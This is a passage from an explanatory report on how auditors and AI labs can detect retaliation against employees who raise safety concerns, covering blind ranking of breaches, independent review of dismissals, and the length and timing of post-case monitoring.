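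The fourth question often produces the best evidence. Suppose the security team found that nine people had sent internal documents to outsiders over two years, and that three of them had raised safety concerns. The company dismissed those three and warned the other six. If it had chosen three of the nine at random, the chance of picking those three would be 1 in 84. Their breaches may have been worse, however, so the auditor should remove the names and ask a security specialist who doesn't know the outcomes to rank all nine by seriousness. If the three that led to dismissal aren't ranked as the most serious, the company needs a good explanation for why it gave only a warning for a worse breach.

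By her own account, Wang reported her mistake within minutes. A company may have to act on a self-reported breach, but if it dismisses people for breaches they could have hidden, others will hide theirs. The auditor should check whether the penalty took the self-report into account.

It is better to ask these questions before a dismissal than after. Someone outside the employee's reporting line should review every proposed dismissal on a safety team, with power to delay it. Reviewing only the dismissals of employees who had raised concerns would reveal to managers who they were. Internal audit shouldn't do these reviews, because it will later have to test them. If the chief executive or the head of safety wants the dismissal, the reviewer should answer to a board committee with its own lawyer.

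The review also serves the company's interest, because California courts can require a company to prove that it would have dismissed a covered employee even if they had not spoken up. When the review finds that a dismissal was justified, the company should tell staff as much as privacy allows about the rule the employee broke, because a phrase like "breach of trust" doesn't tell them which conduct to avoid.

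### How long to keep checking

OpenAI's policy provides for contact 30 to 45 days after some types of misconduct case, but not after a safety review. The Future of Life Institute's standard is at least 12 months of monitoring after a case closes.

A check after a month or so is useful because it can catch an abrupt dismissal, a sudden transfer or a colleague who has stopped speaking to the reporter in time to put things right. But it is too early to catch most of what a resentful manager can do. If a company reviews pay and performance once a year and a case closes on a random day, the chance that the next review falls within 45 days is 45/365, or about 12%. A twelve-month window always includes one full review cycle. Aschenbrenner says he wrote his memo in 2023, and OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, so even if his account is right, a check 45 days after the memo would have found him still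 employed.

A twelve-month window can still miss retaliation. If it starts when the case closes, it leaves out the investigation, when the accused person may be angriest, so the company should start counting on the day of the report. A manager can also wait to retaliate. If the first review comes only two weeks after the report, the rating may reflect earlier work, so the company should check the next review as well.

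Follow-up calls and monitoring of ratings and pay can catch different signs of retaliation. A call at 30 days works only if the reporter has noticed something and trusts the caller enough to mention it. A comparison of ratings and pay doesn't depend on either, but it comes late and won't show that she is no longer invited to meetings. A lab could reasonably call at one, three, six and 12 months and run the comparison after each pay review. The caller should be someone the reporter chose, and never her manager.

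The calls should include witnesses and technical advisers, who may have told an investigator something a director didn't want to hear. If a reporter has left, the caller should also ask her on the last call whether the company has given her a bad reference, brought up her old contract or kept her out of a share sale. The auditor can test this arrangement by listing when each call was due in last year's closed cases and counting how many took place.
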